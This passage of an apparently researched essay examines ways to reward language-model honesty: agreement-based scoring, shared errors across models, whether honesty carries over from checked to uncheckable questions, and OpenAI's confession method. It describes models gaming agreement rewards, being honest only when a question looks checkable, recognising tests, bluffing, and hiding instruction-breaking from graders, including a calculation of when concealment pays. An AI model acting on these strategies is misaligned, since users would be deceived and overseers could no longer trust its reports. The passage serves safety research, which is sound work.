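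According to the survey, the set-up was also closer to paying people for matching a stand-in for the outcome than to full reciprocal scoring, in which groups predict each other's forecasts. A second study covered questions with no observable outcome, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not its accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, still see reciprocal scoring as a promising way to judge forecasts about catastrophes, where waiting for the outcome would be too dangerous.

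People have ordinary reasons to expect other forecasters to aim for the truth. Models rewarded only for matching one another lack those reasons, and they could match perfectly by putting every probability at 50%.

### When the answerers share a mistake

All these methods can reward an error that the answerers share. Suppose several models give the same invented birthday. The expert in Qiu's method might give that date a probability of 1 in 365 at first and 50% after reading one of the answers. Each model that gives the date would then earn about 5.2 for helping the expert predict another model's answer. A model that says "I don't know" doesn't help predict the date and earns about zero. If the models had invented different dates, as DeepSeek-V3 did when Kalai asked for his birthday, their answers would not have helped predict one another and would have earned little.

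Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to identify which one.

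Asking the same model again doesn't reliably expose a wrong answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) examined nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Anthropic's Sonnet, asking each model the same questions three more times. On four of DeepSeek's errors and two of Sonnet's, all three new answers supported the original mistake.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cleverer rule than voting could help. They drew 25 answers from each of five open models, for 125 votes per question, and compared five ways of combining them. One was Prelec's "surprisingly popular" rule, which is related to the truth serum and picks whichever answer has more support than the group predicted. No rule consistently beat a single answer. On forecasting questions about events after the models' training,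 every rule did about as well as guessing.

On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Prelec's surprisingly popular rule chose the wrong answer 80% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because the exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed. The rule needs a minority who know the right answer and expect the majority to miss it, and such a minority will be rare on questions chosen this way. But the rule did not reliably do well on the other question sets either.

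Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with scores as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strings had no correct answers, so shared knowledge cannot explain this. Models evidently share tendencies in choosing answers as well as knowledge, and rewarding agreement would strengthen both.

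One reply to this objection is that shared errors may be uncommon on some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models can identify correct reasoning very well. Among 198 science problems, it found four genuine cases in which a whole panel agreed on a wrong answer. Each came from a shared convention or assumption, such as reporting a heat of formation per mole. A 2% rate is tolerable for choosing answers, but in training a model could learn to exploit these errors, as models did with the trigger words in Egashira's experiments.

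Another reply is to use more varied models. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the pool of participants is large and representative enough, honesty stays close to the best strategy even when participants start with different beliefs. They did not solve the problem of participants who deceive together. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) combined models from three families and used a few thousand labelled examples to learn when to trust their agreement. This is sensible, but the labels come from questions somebody could check, and what was learned from them may not hold for questions nobody can check.

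A more modest proposal is to use disagreement as a warning. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* concludes that agreement may help show which questions need evidence, tools or a person, though it doesn't prove that an answer is true. A developer could use disagreement this way without rewarding models for agreeing, and so avoid teaching them to seek agreement for its own sake.

### Does honesty carry over from checked questions?

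Developers can use a Brier or three-valued reward on questions with known answers and hope the model becomes more honest in general. Some tests are encouraging. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that training with the Brier score improved calibration on question sets outside the training data, while training with a right-or-wrong reward made it worse. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, training on unanswerable maths problems also made models more willing to decline factual questions they could not answer. Training models to forecast world events has improved their calibration on unrelated tests.

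The effect can be narrow. OpenAI's training on missing images and broken tools greatly reduced bluffing in similar situations, but improved abstention much less on a broader set of questions. The effect can also disappear under harder conditions, as it did when Llama, after the repairs by Leng's team, had to answer maths problems without showing its working.

Even a change of prompt can undo the benefit. Mytsyk and colleagues compared their method with pinpoint tuning, which uses correct answers to adjust only the parts of a model that seem responsible for sycophancy. Pinpoint tuning raised accuracy under pressure by 19 points with the prompt used in training, but lowered it by 12 points with a prompt that also asked for a prediction. Stated confidence is also sensitive to wording. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asking for confidence in the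 same answers with equivalent wordings moved 4% to 9% of them across an 80% threshold.

All of these tests used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored them. They therefore show only whether honesty carries over to new checkable questions, not whether it carries over to uncheckable ones. Forecasting comes closest to testing the latter, because nobody knows the answer when the model makes its prediction but anyone can check it later. However, a model may still handle a question that will be settled next month very differently from one that never will be. Christiano was unsure whether training on short-range predictions would make even long-range ones trustworthy.

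A model could learn to be honest only when a question looks checkable. On checked questions, it would score as well as a model that is honest everywhere. On the rest, it would score higher if the reward depended on approval from raters who favour confidence. Developers could remove that advantage by leaving unverifiable questions out of training. The two models would then score the same, and which one training produced would depend on which habit was easier to learn.

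Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiments offer some hope, because training on correct programs also changed the model's verdicts on faulty ones. Habits seem to spread easily between questions that a model doesn't yet distinguish, so developers have most reason to rely on this transfer when the checked questions look like the unchecked ones. For example, they could ask about obscure facts recorded in a private archive, phrase the questions like any others, and check the answers against the archive.

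This becomes harder as models get better at recognising tests, which GPT-6 Astra seemed to do more often than its predecessor. A probe of a model's activations depends on the same kind of transfer, because developers must calibrate it on questions whose answers they already know.

### Paying separately for a confession

A developer can also leave the answer's reward unchanged and add a separate reward for reporting honestly on the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this method. After answering, the model writes a confession that reports whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. A grader scores the confession only for honesty.

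The reward for confessing has to stay separate from the reward for the task. In a January 2026 post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model reports itself. With separate rewards, they explain, a model that misbehaved can collect the reward for admitting it and still keep whatever the misbehaviour earned.

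A small calculation shows how much this separation matters. Suppose a bluff has fooled the first grader and earned 1 point, and a second grader gives another point for a confession that seems honest. Let $d$ be the chance that the second grader notices a concealed bluff.

| | Admit the bluff | Conceal the bluff | Admitting pays more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 2 | $2-d$ | $d$ is above 0 |
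| Exposure also cancels the answer's point | 1 | $2(1-d)$ | $d$ is above 50% |

With separate rewards, the model has a reason to admit the bluff even if the grader rarely notices concealment. If the model lost its first point by admitting the bluff, the grader would have to catch more than half of the concealed bluffs to give it that reason.

Under this arrangement, confessions reveal bluffing but don't discourage it, because the model can still be rewarded for a bluff. If a developer later used confessions to lower the answers' rewards, the model would again have a reason to hide its bluffing. Developers can still use confessions outside training, for instance to withhold an answer or send it to a person for review.

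In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so the proportion of lapses the model hid depends on how often it misbehaved. It would have hidden one lapse in ten if it broke instructions in 44% of cases, but half of them if it did so in 8.8%. The company calls the method a proof of concept, and Barak and colleagues hypothesise that such training will produce the most honest confessions possible.

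The second grader still needs something it can check. If a model says that it ran the tests, the grader can check the log to see whether it did, even when the grader cannot judge the code. Checking a confession can therefore be much easier than checking the answer. But the grader must catch false admissions as well as false denials. If every admission earned the point, a model could get it by confessing to a guess after every answer, and users would learn nothing from the confessions.

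When a model may have bluffed about a fact, such as someone's birthday, no log records whether it was guessing. A grader could ask the same question ten times in separate conversations. If the model gives seven different dates, it was guessing, and the grader can establish this without knowing the right date. If it gives the same date every time, it may know the date or may have a fixed false belief. A model with a false belief might honestly confess to nothing, and the grader would have no grounds to object.
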